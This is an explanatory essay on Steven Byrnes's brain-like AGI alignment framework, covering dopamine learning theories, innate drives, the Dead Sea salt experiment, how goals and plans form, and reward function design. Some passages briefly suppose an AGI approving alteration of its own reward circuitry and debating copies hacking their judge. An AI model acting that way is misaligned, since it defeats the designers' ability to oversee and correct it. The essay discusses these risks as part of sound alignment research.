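Vijay Namboodiri's group at the University of California, San Francisco, rejects the TD interpretation. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues in the group proposed that animals learn by looking backward. After a tone, a TD learner estimates how much reward will follow. The group's algorithm, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), instead starts from a reward and identifies which earlier events tend to precede rewards. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) summarizes the group's view as dopamine conveying a causal association rather than a prediction error. In one test, the group gave mice sips of sugar water at random times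 with no warning. A prediction error should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar water in that place, but the dopamine response grew.

In the group's recent paper, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a quarter-second tone meant sugar water was coming. One set of mice had 50 trials a day, 60 seconds apart, and the other had six, 600 seconds apart. The first set needed 94 trials on average before they began licking in response to the tone, and the second needed 8.8. Both therefore learned in about the same total waiting time, roughly 94 minutes for the first set and 88 for the second. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials in the second set, 3.6 compared with 36, though the experimenters measured dopamine in only twelve mice.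 Waits of 30 and 300 seconds again gave a tenfold difference, and mice learning to fear a shock showed the same scaling.

In ordinary TD learning, the modeller picks the learning rate, so the model can reproduce these numbers but doesn't predict them. ANCCR does predict them, because learning happens at each reward and the time since the last reward determines how much the animal learns. A defender of TD could keep the prediction error by adding a rule that raises the learning rate in proportion to the wait, but that rule would be an extra assumption. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) makes a related criticism of all models that learn trial by trial, which is that they predict the strength of an association, which nobody can observe, without specifying how it relates to behaviour.

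Qian and colleagues designed an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. They taught mice that a cue meant reward, then added extra rewards between trials. A second cue announced the extra rewards for some mice but not for others. If the original cue now precedes half of all rewards, it does so in both groups, so a simple retrospective learner, which looks backward from each reward, should lose interest in the cue equally in both. For a forward-looking learner, unannounced rewards raise the expectation of reward in that place generally, so the original cue adds less, whereas announced rewards raise only the value of the second cue. Unannounced rewards did weaken the association between the original cue and reward more, as the forward-looking account predicts.

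*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), from Namboodiri's side, responds that animals may treat two cues that lead to the same reward as the same kind of cue. Every reward in the group with announced rewards would then still follow "a cue", which would protect the original association. That could be true, but it saves ANCCR by adding an assumption, much as an adjustable learning rate would save TD.

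*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) retains the prediction-error account but concludes that the dopamine signal may also directly change how vigorously an animal responds on the same trial. The evidence comes from stimulating dopamine neurons at random while a cue was present. The paper leaves for later work the number of trials an animal needs before it responds at all, which is what Burke and colleagues measured, so both groups may be right about the quantity they studied. For now, TD remains a good description of how dopamine behaves in many simple tasks, but it is doubtful that it describes what sets the pace of learning.

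### More than one kind of error

In the 1997 recordings, dopamine neurons behaved much alike, with 55 to 80% of them showing each response. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) still described their output as a global reward signal. Later studies have found differences between the neurons that would matter to someone copying them.

Will Dabney and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from dopamine neurons in mice that received rewards of unpredictable size. The same middling reward raised the firing of some neurons and lowered that of others, as though the prediction were low for the first group and high for the second. Together, such neurons could let the brain learn the distribution of likely rewards, much as a set of predictors could if each gave different weight to rewards above and below its prediction. Paul Masset and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine neurons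 in mice also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards, which could let the brain hold short-term and long-term estimates at once.

Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) studied the tail of the striatum in mice that were learning to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine there tracked how unexpected a movement was, regardless of its value. This signal, called an action prediction error, strengthens whatever the animal does repeatedly in a given situation. An AI system that used the same signal would keep some habits merely because it had repeated them, and changing the reward function wouldn't quickly remove them.

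Rachel Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for some of this variety. In their model, each dopamine neuron computes its error from only some features of the situation, such as the animal's position. Single neurons therefore look idiosyncratic, but the population still trains an estimate of reward. Byrnes thinks this model is probably closer to his own view of the circuit than anything else in the literature, though not a perfect match.

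Byrnes's safety argument requires only that built-in signals train a learned estimate of what is worth doing, not that the brain computes a TD error. ANCCR also starts from built-in rewards. Byrnes says it makes no difference for his purposes whether dopamine carries the training target itself or the error. Engineers can also use TD learning in an AGI whether or not mice do. But if animals learn by looking back from a reward to its causes, they may settle on different concepts as those causes than a TD learner would. That would weaken any forecast of an AGI's goals based on how people acquire theirs.

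### What the cortex knows at birth

A veteran of the field told Byrnes that asking which parts of the brain learn from scratch sounds too much like "nature versus nurture", which everyone debated in the 1990s and then got sick of. So in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he has to guess where most people stand on the question.

Byrnes counts Randall O'Reilly among his supporters. O'Reilly works in the connectionist tradition, which models the mind as networks that learn from experience, and has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both work on brain-inspired AI, would probably accept most of the picture. George Ellis and Mark Solms draw nearly the same boundary in their book *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017). Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's two-part account a remarkable synthesis.

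The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably disagree strongly, since they hold that natural selection equipped the mind with specialized modules. So would Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist whose models of infants start with some grasp of objects and other minds. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex starts out like a network that evolution has already trained, and experience only adjusts it.

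If Byrnes is right, the brainstem and hypothalamus must control everything useful that a newborn does. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph (2023) argue that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. They think much of the literature on infants wrongly attributes to the cortex behaviour that the brainstem controls. But infant behaviour is hard to interpret. Two respected books report as fact that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, while other researchers find that newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Even a real ability at three months might be learned, because by then a baby has been awake for about four million seconds, and some learning could take place in the womb.

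The human cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, or under 8 billion bits, which is less than one bit for every six of these cells. A compact rule could still produce a regular pattern, but it couldn't specify billions of arbitrary connections. Byrnes infers that the fine wiring is random, as it seems to be in the corresponding cells of fruit flies, where genetically identical animals have different connections. Whatever receives randomly mixed signals has to learn what they mean. This argument is good for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where only some areas have a comparable layer of cells.

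He also believes that all parts of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm. Vision, language and planning are so different that one algorithm could probably do all three only by learning them from different inputs. Opponents can deny that the cortex is so uniform.

Some of the best evidence against Byrnes's hypothesis comes from rats. Two teams reported in 2010 that when rat pups first leave the nest, their brains already contain cells that fire only when the head points in a certain direction, and that these cells are almost as precise as an adult's. Some of them are in the cortex, which suggests that it has built-in knowledge of space. Byrnes could reply that the direction signal starts in the brainstem and hypothalamus and that the cortex merely receives it, which fits the known anatomy of the circuit. But his hypothesis is then hard to refute, since a supporter can nearly always look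 for a source lower in the brain or for some earlier learning.

Byrnes's own confidence comes mainly from years of assuming that the cortex learns from scratch and trying to explain facts of psychology under that constraint, which he says keeps going well. This is some evidence, but he is judging his own explanations, and ingenious people can explain a great deal from a false premise. It is also unsettled how the cortex learns, if it does. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) describes predictive coding, in which each level of the cortex passes on only the errors in its predictions, as influential but still lacking undisputed direct evidence. Byrnes's claim does not depend on that theory being correct.

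### Built-in drives in the hypothalamus

The other half of the claim, that drives are innate and sit mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, has better support. When Dayu Lin and colleagues (2011) used light to switch on a group of cells in the hypothalamus of male mice, the mice attacked other males, females and even an inflated rubber glove. Silencing the same area reduced fighting. Zheng Wu and colleagues (2014) found cells at the front of the hypothalamus that promote parenting. Virgin male mice often attack pups, but when the experimenters activated these cells, the males groomed the pups instead.

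Johannes Kohl and colleagues (2018) then traced the parenting cells to their targets. Activating the branch that leads to the main dopamine area made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups, while activating a branch to the brainstem made them groom the pups after reaching them. Byrnes proposes a similar arrangement, in which one built-in circuit both triggers a behaviour directly and makes its object worth pursuing.

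Experience does affect these cells, though. Ryan Remedios and colleagues (2017) found that in male mice with no social experience, other males and females activated overlapping groups of cells in the aggression area. The two groups separated only after the mice had some experience, and half an hour of sexual contact was enough to start the process. Byrnes allows for adjustable settings in the hypothalamus, such as a rat circuit that raises the appetite for salt after repeated shortages, but learning to tell the sexes apart looks like more than adjusting a setting. He could say that the learning happens in the amygdala, which sends input to these cells and is part of his Learning Subsystem, but that would need testing.

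However this dispute ends, it would be difficult to write a reward function that refers to the learned concepts of an AGI that learned from scratch, because the difficulty comes from the AGI's own design. The dispute does affect how useful people are as an example. If people develop kindness with a cortex that starts out empty, a fairly small amount of built-in circuitry must be enough to produce it, and a designer might hope to copy that circuitry. If evolution also built concepts of persons and fairness into the cortex, the designer would have much more to copy.

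### A bank of predictors

Byrnes assigns the short-term predictors to the extended striatum, a group of structures that includes the caudate, putamen, nucleus accumbens, lateral septum and part of the amygdala. Their main neurons, called medium spiny neurons, would compute the predictions. The predictions go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, and dopamine neurons bring back the training signal. In *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, he estimates that the valence predictor takes up perhaps 20% of the extended striatum in rodents. The hundreds of predictors for bodily reactions, such as freezing or releasing cortisol, would each take up a tiny fraction of one percent, mostly in the amygdala, the septum and the outer shell of the nucleus accumbens.

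Byrnes cites several findings that fit the design. One study followed two small populations of amygdala neurons, distinct from the embryo onward, and found that they respond in different circumstances and connect to different targets. Anatomists describe the outputs of the accumbens shell and the nearby amygdala as tangled and running in every direction, which is what hundreds of separate connections to hundreds of destinations might look like. Some dopamine neurons burst when something bad happens, and four of the five regions they reach are places where he puts bodily predictors. A mouse that freezes in terror would need such a burst to train its predictor for freezing. Fruit flies also have an array of small learning modules that use dopamine as a training signal.

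None of this shows that a particular patch of amygdala learns to predict a particular reaction from its own signal. Byrnes acknowledges this and says he has no very solid evidence either way. In 2024 he rewrote much of his account of the anatomy, explaining that he had been confused about many things two years earlier. He also dropped one finding after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that it had a different explanation. To his credit, he records these changes, but they suggest that the computational idea came first and that the anatomy doesn't yet constrain it very tightly.

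### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Behaviour gives stronger evidence than anatomy that a single learned value is not enough. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, worked with rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a solution about three times as salty as seawater ran into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The tube was necessary because rats won't normally drink anything that salty. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, was followed by sugar water through the tube, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of the levers.

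The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes staying pressed against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The next day they brought out the levers again but delivered no liquid. The rats had not tasted the salt since the injection and had never learned that it could be pleasant.

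The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and gnawed it. They pressed it down over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them excitable. More than 80% also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues near the end of the lever's appearance, as rats do when something tastes good. When the salt came, they showed 40 times as many of these signs of pleasure as before. Several days later, with their salt balance restored, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever, again without tasting the strong solution in between.

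Robinson and Berridge also looked for a marker of recent activity in the brains of other rats. In salt-hungry rats that saw the salt lever, activity was about 1,700% higher in the part of the nucleus accumbens that responded most. Salt hunger without the lever had smaller effects in fewer brain areas.

The group of rats was small, and the researchers concede that learning to like the sugar lever may have made it easier for another lever to become attractive. But other experiments also support the basic effect. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes earlier studies in which salt-hungry rats sought out a sour or bitter flavour that they had previously tasted only mixed with salt, even when the salt was gone.

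### Why one stored value is not enough

Suppose a TD critic has learned a value of −8 for the salt lever. The injection changes what salt would be worth, say from −8 to +8, but the critic learns only from rewards it receives, and none has arrived. The lever's value is therefore still −8 when it appears, and the rat should back away. Once the rat starts tasting salt again, a critic with a learning rate of 0.1 would move to −6.4 after the first taste and would need seven tastes to get above zero, whereas the real rats needed none. Giving the critic information about the body's salt level doesn't help by itself, because the critic has never been trained at that level and nothing would push its estimate in the right direction.

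Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, show how little has to change. Their model learns a separate value for each type of reward with the ordinary TD rule, then adds the values up according to present need:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Here V₁ might be the expected amount of salt and m₁ how much the body currently needs salt. When m₁ goes from negative to positive, the value of the lever reverses at once, although no stored number has changed. As long as the needs stay constant, the total is exactly what a single TD critic would learn. Many experiments keep their animals at a steady level of thirst, which may be why the single critic looked adequate for so long.

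The model implies that dopamine neurons should specialize to some degree by type of reward. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that could test this, in which a monkey received either juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to cues for juice and others to cues for banana. But the data come from 19 neurons in one animal, and the researchers call the test preliminary.

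Byrnes's salt predictor works on much the same principle, but other explanations of the rat's behavior are possible. In the incentive salience model of 2009, the brain immediately recalculates the learned value of a cue according to the state of the body. Or the rat might plan, using its world model to predict the taste of salt and then evaluating it. Millidge and colleagues doubt this, because such planning seems to need a cortex, and fruit flies adjust to their bodily needs without one. A rat that planned would still need some innate signal that salt, which it has only ever found disgusting, would now be welcome.

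Dopamine recordings show that bodily need changes both the reward itself and the response to cues that predict it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that the taste of salt made rats' dopamine neurons fire below their resting rate when the rats had enough salt, but caused larger peaks than sugar did when they were salt-depleted. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) found that a cue for food releases less dopamine as soon as a rat is full, without any new pairings of cue and food. Both results count against a fixed stored value, but neither favors Byrnes's bank of predictors over its rivals.

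Byrnes's version adds an account of when the instant change should fail, as it did for the thirsty rats and their sugar water. He points out that the salt arrived the moment its lever withdrew, whereas these rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of bodily reactions fade within seconds or a few steps, while valence carries over much longer distances. In support of this, rats that had learned the routine while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but seldom opened the flap to get the food. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who helped run this line of research, had a similar experience in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening from too much wine. The next day he set out cheerfully to find more watermelon and felt nausea only when he got close to the stalls. One test would be to put a longer gap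 between the lever and the salt and see whether the rats still rush to the lever.

A designer could build a bank of predictors into an AGI even if the brain had none. But the safety argument depends partly on the brain having one, because the bank is Byrnes's main candidate for how simple built-in code comes to respond to thoughts it can't read, and people are the only evidence that such code can give rise to concern for others. If he is right about the fading, a predictor copied from the brain would warn of harm seconds away far more reliably than of harm at the end of a long plan. That would be a practical problem, because designers would most want to check an AGI's long plans.

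## How the system forms goals and plans

The predictors can score a plan, but a different part of the system, which Byrnes calls the Thought Generator, has to come up with one. In the brain it is roughly the cortex, and in reinforcement learning terms it combines the world model with the actor. Byrnes uses "thought" to mean whatever this part is doing at a given moment, such as seeing a door, remembering a tune or intending to stand up.

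The senses and the world model limit which thoughts are possible. Someone at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it but can't decide to see one, and nobody can picture an octagon that is spinning and motionless at once. Within those limits, the Thought Generator could produce many kinds of thought, such as a memory, a daydream or a decision to stand up, and it learns by reinforcement which kinds to produce.

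### One cycle of the loop

Suppose someone lying in bed thinks "I'm going to get up".

1. The Thought Generator settles on this thought, which is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex.
2. The Thought Assessors turn the pattern into a list of scores. One is a guess at the thought's valence, and others predict things like shivering or pain.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines the scores with what it senses directly, such as hunger or an aching back, and sets the actual valence. It either accepts the guess or overrides it.
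4. If the valence is good, the thought grows stronger, stays, and starts to move muscles and call up further thoughts. If the valence is bad, the Thought Generator drops the thought and produces another, probably one that involves staying in bed.
5. The learned parts update. The Thought Assessors move their scores toward the signals from the Steering Subsystem, and the Thought Generator becomes more likely to produce thoughts with high valence. It also corrects its world model whenever the senses contradict a prediction.

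An override in step 3 can come from the Steering Subsystem's own senses, as when it detects pain or a slithering snake. It can also come from one of the other scores, which is how Byrnes explains the rats in the Dead Sea salt experiment. Each signal has its own switch, so the system can accept the valence guess while overriding the score for goosebumps.

The system needs the scores because built-in code can't interpret the unlabelled patterns in a learned world model. A Thought Assessor can use these patterns because it learns from experience which ones usually precede the signal it predicts. In Byrnes's example, the neurons that represent kittens shivering in the cold rain help him understand a picture of wet kittens. His predictor for crying has also learned to use those neurons as context, so he can bring on tears by imagining the kittens, even though he can't cry at will.

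The Thought Generator and the Thought Assessors have to learn from different signals. If the rule that makes the Thought Generator seek high valence could also adjust the valence predictor, the quickest way to get high valence would be to make the predictor assign it to everything. Byrnes thinks any brain that used a single rule for both would ruin itself this way almost immediately.

### How one slice of cake creates a desire

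Byrnes's main example of a goal is his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. Before his first bite, predictive learning had already given him a concept of eating this cake, and if asked, he would have said it was going to be delicious. But his Thought Assessors had not yet been trained on eating it, so they predicted only a mild reaction.

Signals from his tongue went to the cortex, where the world model used them to recognize and remember the taste. They also went to the brainstem, where built-in circuits responded to the sweetness, the texture and his level of hunger by producing saliva, a change in heart rate and a strongly positive valence. This reaction was much larger than the Thought Assessors had predicted, so the override corrected them. They strengthened their connections from whatever was active at the time, including the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta".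 Since then, any thought that activates this concept has had a higher valence.

Credit assignment is the step in which the system determines which concepts get credit for a reward. In Byrnes's first approximation, the credit goes to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. This rule involves no reasoning about causes, so it can credit the wrong concept.

The genome builds a circuit that responds to sweet food, but it doesn't specify a desire for a particular cake such as prinsesstårta. That desire forms when credit assignment links the circuit's response to a learned concept of the cake. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes therefore warns against treating innate drives as goals. A drive is a small mechanism that outputs certain signals in certain situations, whereas a goal such as getting out of debt is made of learned concepts.

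Knowing that something would be rewarding doesn't create a desire for it. Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He has read how it acts on dopamine and is confident it would give him very intense feelings, but the idea of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. People become addicted by using cocaine, not by reading about it, because credit assignment responds strongly to the experience and hardly at all to the description. In the same way, a brain-like AGI could correctly predict that an action would bring it a great deal of reward and not want to take it.

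### From the desire to a plan

Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of how wanting more cake leads him to do something dull like phoning a bakery, but he offers a sketch. An idle thought about the cake, a possible plan to get some, a decision to carry out the plan and a fork on its way to the mouth all involve the same concept, and each feels more real than the one before. From early in life, the brain learns through TD learning that the most real thoughts often come just before an actual reward, and that less real thoughts often come just before more real ones. When a new concept becomes attractive, the whole series of thoughts therefore gains value at once, with the most real thoughts gaining the most.

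In an invented example, the idle thought has a valence of 1, the possible plan 3 and the decision 5. Moving from the idle thought to the plan raises the valence, so the plan tends to stay, while slipping back lowers it. The system therefore tends to move toward making a decision and acting on it, without a separate planning module that works backward from the goal.

Byrnes used to suggest that a thought feels more real when it activates the relevant concept more strongly. A reader objected that vividly imagining eating cake surely activates the concept of cake more than looking up a cash machine to get money for the ingredients. If Byrnes were right, people would daydream about cake and never bake it. Byrnes rewrote the passage in January 2026 and no longer commits to an explanation of what makes a thought feel real. He argues that people can tell a workable plan from a fantasy, so some signal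 in the cortex must mark the difference, and the Thought Assessors can learn to use it. He expects fantasies to keep some value because they sometimes lead to plans.

This answer is plausible for people, but an engineer would still have to ensure that an AGI's world model had such a signal and that it was reliable. Without one, the system might come to prefer imagining good outcomes to bringing them about.

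Dropping bad thoughts also interferes with planning. The thought that a cherished plan will fail has a negative valence, so the loop tends to drop it when the system ought to examine it. Byrnes connects this with people's habit of thinking too little about how their plans could go wrong. Picturing the opposite outcome can help. For example, someone who can't bear to think about losing a war may be able to think productively about winning it.

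### Two plans, one after the other

Byrnes holds that people compare plans mostly by thinking of one and then the other. "I'll go to the gym" and "I'll go to the café" are different patterns across many of the same neurons, so the cortex can't hold both at once. He thinks simultaneous competition also helps determine which thought forms in the first place, in a way similar to how a lamprey's separate circuits for chasing prey and fleeing predators compete for control of its muscles.

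Recordings from rats support the idea that the brain considers options one at a time. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) found that when a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus represents places along one path and then the other, as though the rat were imagining each in turn. This doesn't show that a valence signal then determines which path the rat takes.

A small calculation shows how hunger can change the outcome. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes proposes that the valence guess for a thought is roughly a weighted sum of the guesses for its parts. Suppose someone is reading a novel on a hard chair and there is cake in the kitchen. The story is worth 4 and the chair −1, so "keep reading" has a guess of 3. The cake is worth 3 and getting up −1, so "fetch the cake" has a guess of 2. The predictor for eating outputs 0 for reading and 5 for fetching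 the cake. Built-in code then applies this rule:

valence = guess + h × eating score

The number h depends on the state of the body. For example, it might be −0.2 after a large meal and 0.8 when the person is hungry.

| | Keep reading | Fetch the cake | Change when the cake comes to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a large meal | 3 − 0.2 × 0 = 3 | 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 | −2 |
| Hungry | 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 | 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 | +3 |

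Suppose a person reading a novel thinks of cake. After a meal, the thought lowers the valence from 3 to 1, and the person goes back to the novel. When the person is hungry, the same thought raises the valence from 3 to 6, so the thought stays and the person stands up, even though the learned numbers are the same in both cases.

The cake has a positive valence even after the meal. If the loop dropped only thoughts with a negative valence, the person would get up every time. The loop therefore has to compare each thought with the one before it. Byrnes calls this comparison implicit and gives no formula. The TD error could serve as the comparison, because without discounting or new reward it equals V(next) − V(now), which is shown in the last column of the table.

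The weighted sum is also a simplification. Someone may love the thought of defeating a hated enemy, even though the enemy's negative valence should lower the thought's valence. Byrnes explains that the sum applies only to the guess and that a social drive overrides it here, but he says he isn't sure of all the details. An AGI designer could use a more complicated critic, but that would make it harder to tell which concept made a plan appealing.

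The state of the body can affect plans for next week. Byrnes imagines phoning a bakery to order a cake while feeling nauseous. He knows he will want the cake by the time it arrives, but the call still feels unpleasant because the thought of ordering it gets a small score for eating, and the built-in code penalizes anything to do with eating while he is nauseous. He might get through the call by thinking of himself as someone who plans ahead, because that way of thinking about the same order gets different scores.

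### What the system can want

In this model, the system can form goals only about concepts it already has. A person might enjoy a pattern of sounds on first hearing it, but can't want or plan to hear it before having any idea of it. Even if the system forms a concept of something like human freedom, that concept may not match the designer's, because each has learned a different model of the world.

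The concepts can describe actions as well as results. The thought "I'm going to the shop, and then I'll have milk" contains both, and either can make it attractive or unattractive. A brain-like AGI could therefore dislike lying as such, even when a lie would get it a result it wants. It could also learn to behave much like a consistent maximizer of some outcome, for instance by noticing that its inconsistencies get in its way, but nothing in the source code requires this.

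Wanting something as a means uses the same mechanism as wanting it for itself. If a person often sees a notification of a like right after opening Twitter, TD learning moves the valence of opening Twitter toward that of the notification. At first, opening the app appeals to them only when they are thinking of likes. Later it appeals even when they aren't, and they may open it without knowing why. The stored valence doesn't record whether it belongs to a means or an end. A means can also keep its appeal for a while after the end has lost its own. Rats, for example, kept pressing a lever for food when they were full.

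Byrnes's series once included a longer passage on means and ends, which he deleted in January 2026 because he had come to think everything in it was wrong, confused or redundant. The learning rule still holds, and it is enough to show that means can turn into ends. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether a designer could prevent it by labelling each valence with its source.

Because valence belongs to a thought, the same plan can be attractive or unattractive depending on which aspect the system attends to. "Going to the gym, as I resolved to at New Year" may have positive valence, while "going to that cold, loud, smelly gym" has negative valence. If someone keeps switching between the two thoughts, TD learning pulls the valences toward each other, so the resolution loses some of its appeal and the noise bothers them a little less.

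Preferences can be circular. Byrnes imagines a prize-winner who is offered two of three sets of plates at a time: five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five ordinary ones. Between the first two sets, the winner takes all fifteen plates because more seems better. Between the fifteen and the five ordinary plates, the winner thinks about average quality and takes the ordinary ones. Between the ordinary plates and the lovely ones, the winner takes the lovely ones. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has run this exact experiment, and he expects that many people wouldn't choose this way. But an AGI whose choices depended on which features it was attending to might pass a test with one pair of options and fail it with another.

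### Preferences about preferences

A smoker who wants to quit will notice that the urge to smoke keeps getting in the way. "My urge to smoke" is a concept like any other, so credit assignment can give it a negative valence. The smoker now wants a cigarette and also wants not to want one. If the next thought is about the taste of the smoke, its valence is positive and the smoker lights up, but if it is about being a person who gives in to an addiction, its valence is negative and the smoker may not smoke.

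People's stated values mostly reflect the second kind of thought. Saying "I'm going to quit" is an action with its own valence, much of which comes from how the speaker expects to look to the listener and very little from the coming week's cravings. Byrnes concludes that someone can be completely sincere in stating their values and still rarely act on them. If an AGI worked the same way, even an honest account of its goals would be a poor guide to what it would do.

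A desire can become part of someone's self-image in more than one way. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of a child who takes pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses. The child may have picked this up from admired older children, or may have loved the films so much that being an expert became part of their self-image.

These preferences also make it hard to predict what values a system would end up with if it reflected on them. Once it comes to like a way of thinking, such as trusting or distrusting its intuitions, that preference affects how it judges everything it considers next. Byrnes sees no obvious reason why this process should reach a single end point, and suspects that different people would end up with importantly different values.

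### Where noble desires come from

In Byrnes's model, a prisoner on hunger strike has a desire to eat and a desire for freedom that both trace back to built-in reward. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to see the brain as a rational cortex trying to control primitive drives, as many people do. On that view, the prisoner wants to eat because of instinct and wants freedom because of reason. Jeff Hawkins, among others, connects reason with the newer parts of the brain and instinct with the older parts.

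He asks why the prisoner cares about freedom and not about ironing the creases out of banknotes. If freedom matters because it leads to something else, the same question applies to that. Eventually the answer has to be something that simply feels good or bad, and in his model only a built-in drive can supply that feeling. For freedom and justice, he thinks the drives are almost certainly social, such as those behind compassion, revenge and the wish for admiration.

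A prisoner on hunger strike wants both freedom and food, but tends to plan ahead only for the first. The prisoner might ask a friend to take the food away, but wouldn't ask a friend to make sure they break their fast. Byrnes's explanation is that planning to control oneself requires thinking about oneself, which people strongly associate with how they look to others. Such plans therefore tend to trigger pride and other social feelings, which support the strike but not the desire to eat. This would explain why the desire for freedom feels like the prisoner's own while hunger feels like an intrusion. However, the explanation depends on a theory of self-awareness that Byrnes sets out elsewhere and that few others have examined.

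The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *On Valence*, writes that researchers increasingly see valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions in people and other animals. Byrnes extends this to deliberate reasoning. In his view, thinking something over is just a series of thoughts, each of which quickly gets its own valence. Someone could accept the claim about intuitive decisions and still hold that a careful argument can move people by some means other than valence.

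In Byrnes's model, neither subsystem is an agent alone. The Learning Subsystem can't hold on to a thought without a valence signal, and the Steering Subsystem has no understanding of the world and no plans. He imagines an AGI or a person thinking "I'm going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem". The Thought Assessors reduce this thought to a list of scores, the Steering Subsystem's built-in code applies its usual rules to them, and the result may well be a high valence. The code would then have approved its own alteration. A designer who had written a bad reward function therefore couldn't count on a wiser, more rational part of the system to resist it.

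### A planner with no reward

The TD rule shows why MuZero, the game-playing program, would never develop an aim if every outcome earned zero reward. In the earlier maze example, the rat might start with values of 6 for the junction and 4 for the corridor, but find no cheese. The junction's value would then fall by a tenth at the end of each run, first to 5.4, then to about 4.9, and on toward zero. The corridor's value would eventually fall toward zero too. Once all the values are zero, the rat values no route above any other, however well it knows the maze.

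This argument works for planners that get all their preferences from reward, as MuZero does, but Byrnes's opponents dispute that the cortex is such a planner. Someone who believes that evolution built goals into the cortex can agree with everything Byrnes says about MuZero, so the example provides little evidence about whether the cortex learns from scratch.

De Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, instead argues that reward signals are evidence about a basic kind of value that the mind already represents as its target. The taste of the cake would then be evidence that the cake is valuable to the person eating it, not what makes it valuable. A planner that only ever received rewards of zero would presumably still have a target but no evidence of how to reach it. It would behave as aimlessly as MuZero, so the thought experiment can't decide between the two accounts.

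Language models provide the best objection. A network trained only to predict human text, without any reward, can still produce arguments for justice and plans to achieve it, because the people who wrote the text cared about justice. Prediction can evidently pass on people's aims, or at least behaviour that looks like having them. Perhaps children also absorb a concern for justice from the people around them, without any built-in drive behind it.

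Byrnes can reply that his design keeps prediction separate from choice. Someone in bed can picture getting up and staying put equally well, and valence decides which one happens. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no such separation, because its prediction of the next word is also what it writes. People also copy selectively, like the child who takes up an interest because admired older children have it, which suggests that a social drive is involved. This is a good reply for a system that starts with an empty world model and chooses by valence, but the rule "no reward, no aims" doesn't hold for every kind of AI. If a designer started with a network trained on human text and added a reward function afterwards, some of the system's goals could come from the text rather than the reward.

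## Writing the reward function

A reward function is outer-aligned if it outputs high reward when the system does what its designer intended and low reward when it doesn't. The designer might start with a rough wish or, in Byrnes's example, a 700-page philosophy book on how an AGI should act ethically. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), the tenth post of his series, he writes that nobody knows how to turn such a book into code that outputs a reward. Designers therefore choose something simpler that code can measure and hope it is close enough to what they intended.

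### What a reward could measure

The traditional choice is a task score, such as points in a game or money in a bank account. A program can compute the score millions of times without human help, and the result is unambiguous. But this works only if the designer can define success in advance.

A person who rewards the system by pressing a button can reward anything they can judge, and can change the task by telling the system what will earn the next press. This is slow and expensive, and people can't always tell whether work is good. A learned model of human approval saves some of that labour. People label examples of good and bad behaviour, a network learns to predict the labels, and its predictions serve as the reward. Chatbot developers use this method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

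All three rewards depend only on the system's visible behaviour or the state of the world. Byrnes calls such rewards behaviorist, after the school of psychology that refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. Almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist. The main exception is curiosity, which rewards the system for finding something new to it and keeps it exploring when other rewards are rare. A designer could also reward or punish particular thoughts, which might make it possible to tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest.

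Some researchers change the task to one with a simple score. Nobody can write a reward for correctly answering a question whose answer is unknown, but a programmer can easily reward winning a debate. AI Safety via Debate proposes having two copies of a system argue opposite sides before a judge, in the hope that the truth will tend to win. Byrnes doubts the argument that this is safe, partly because both copies could gain by hacking the judge.

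### Goodhart's law

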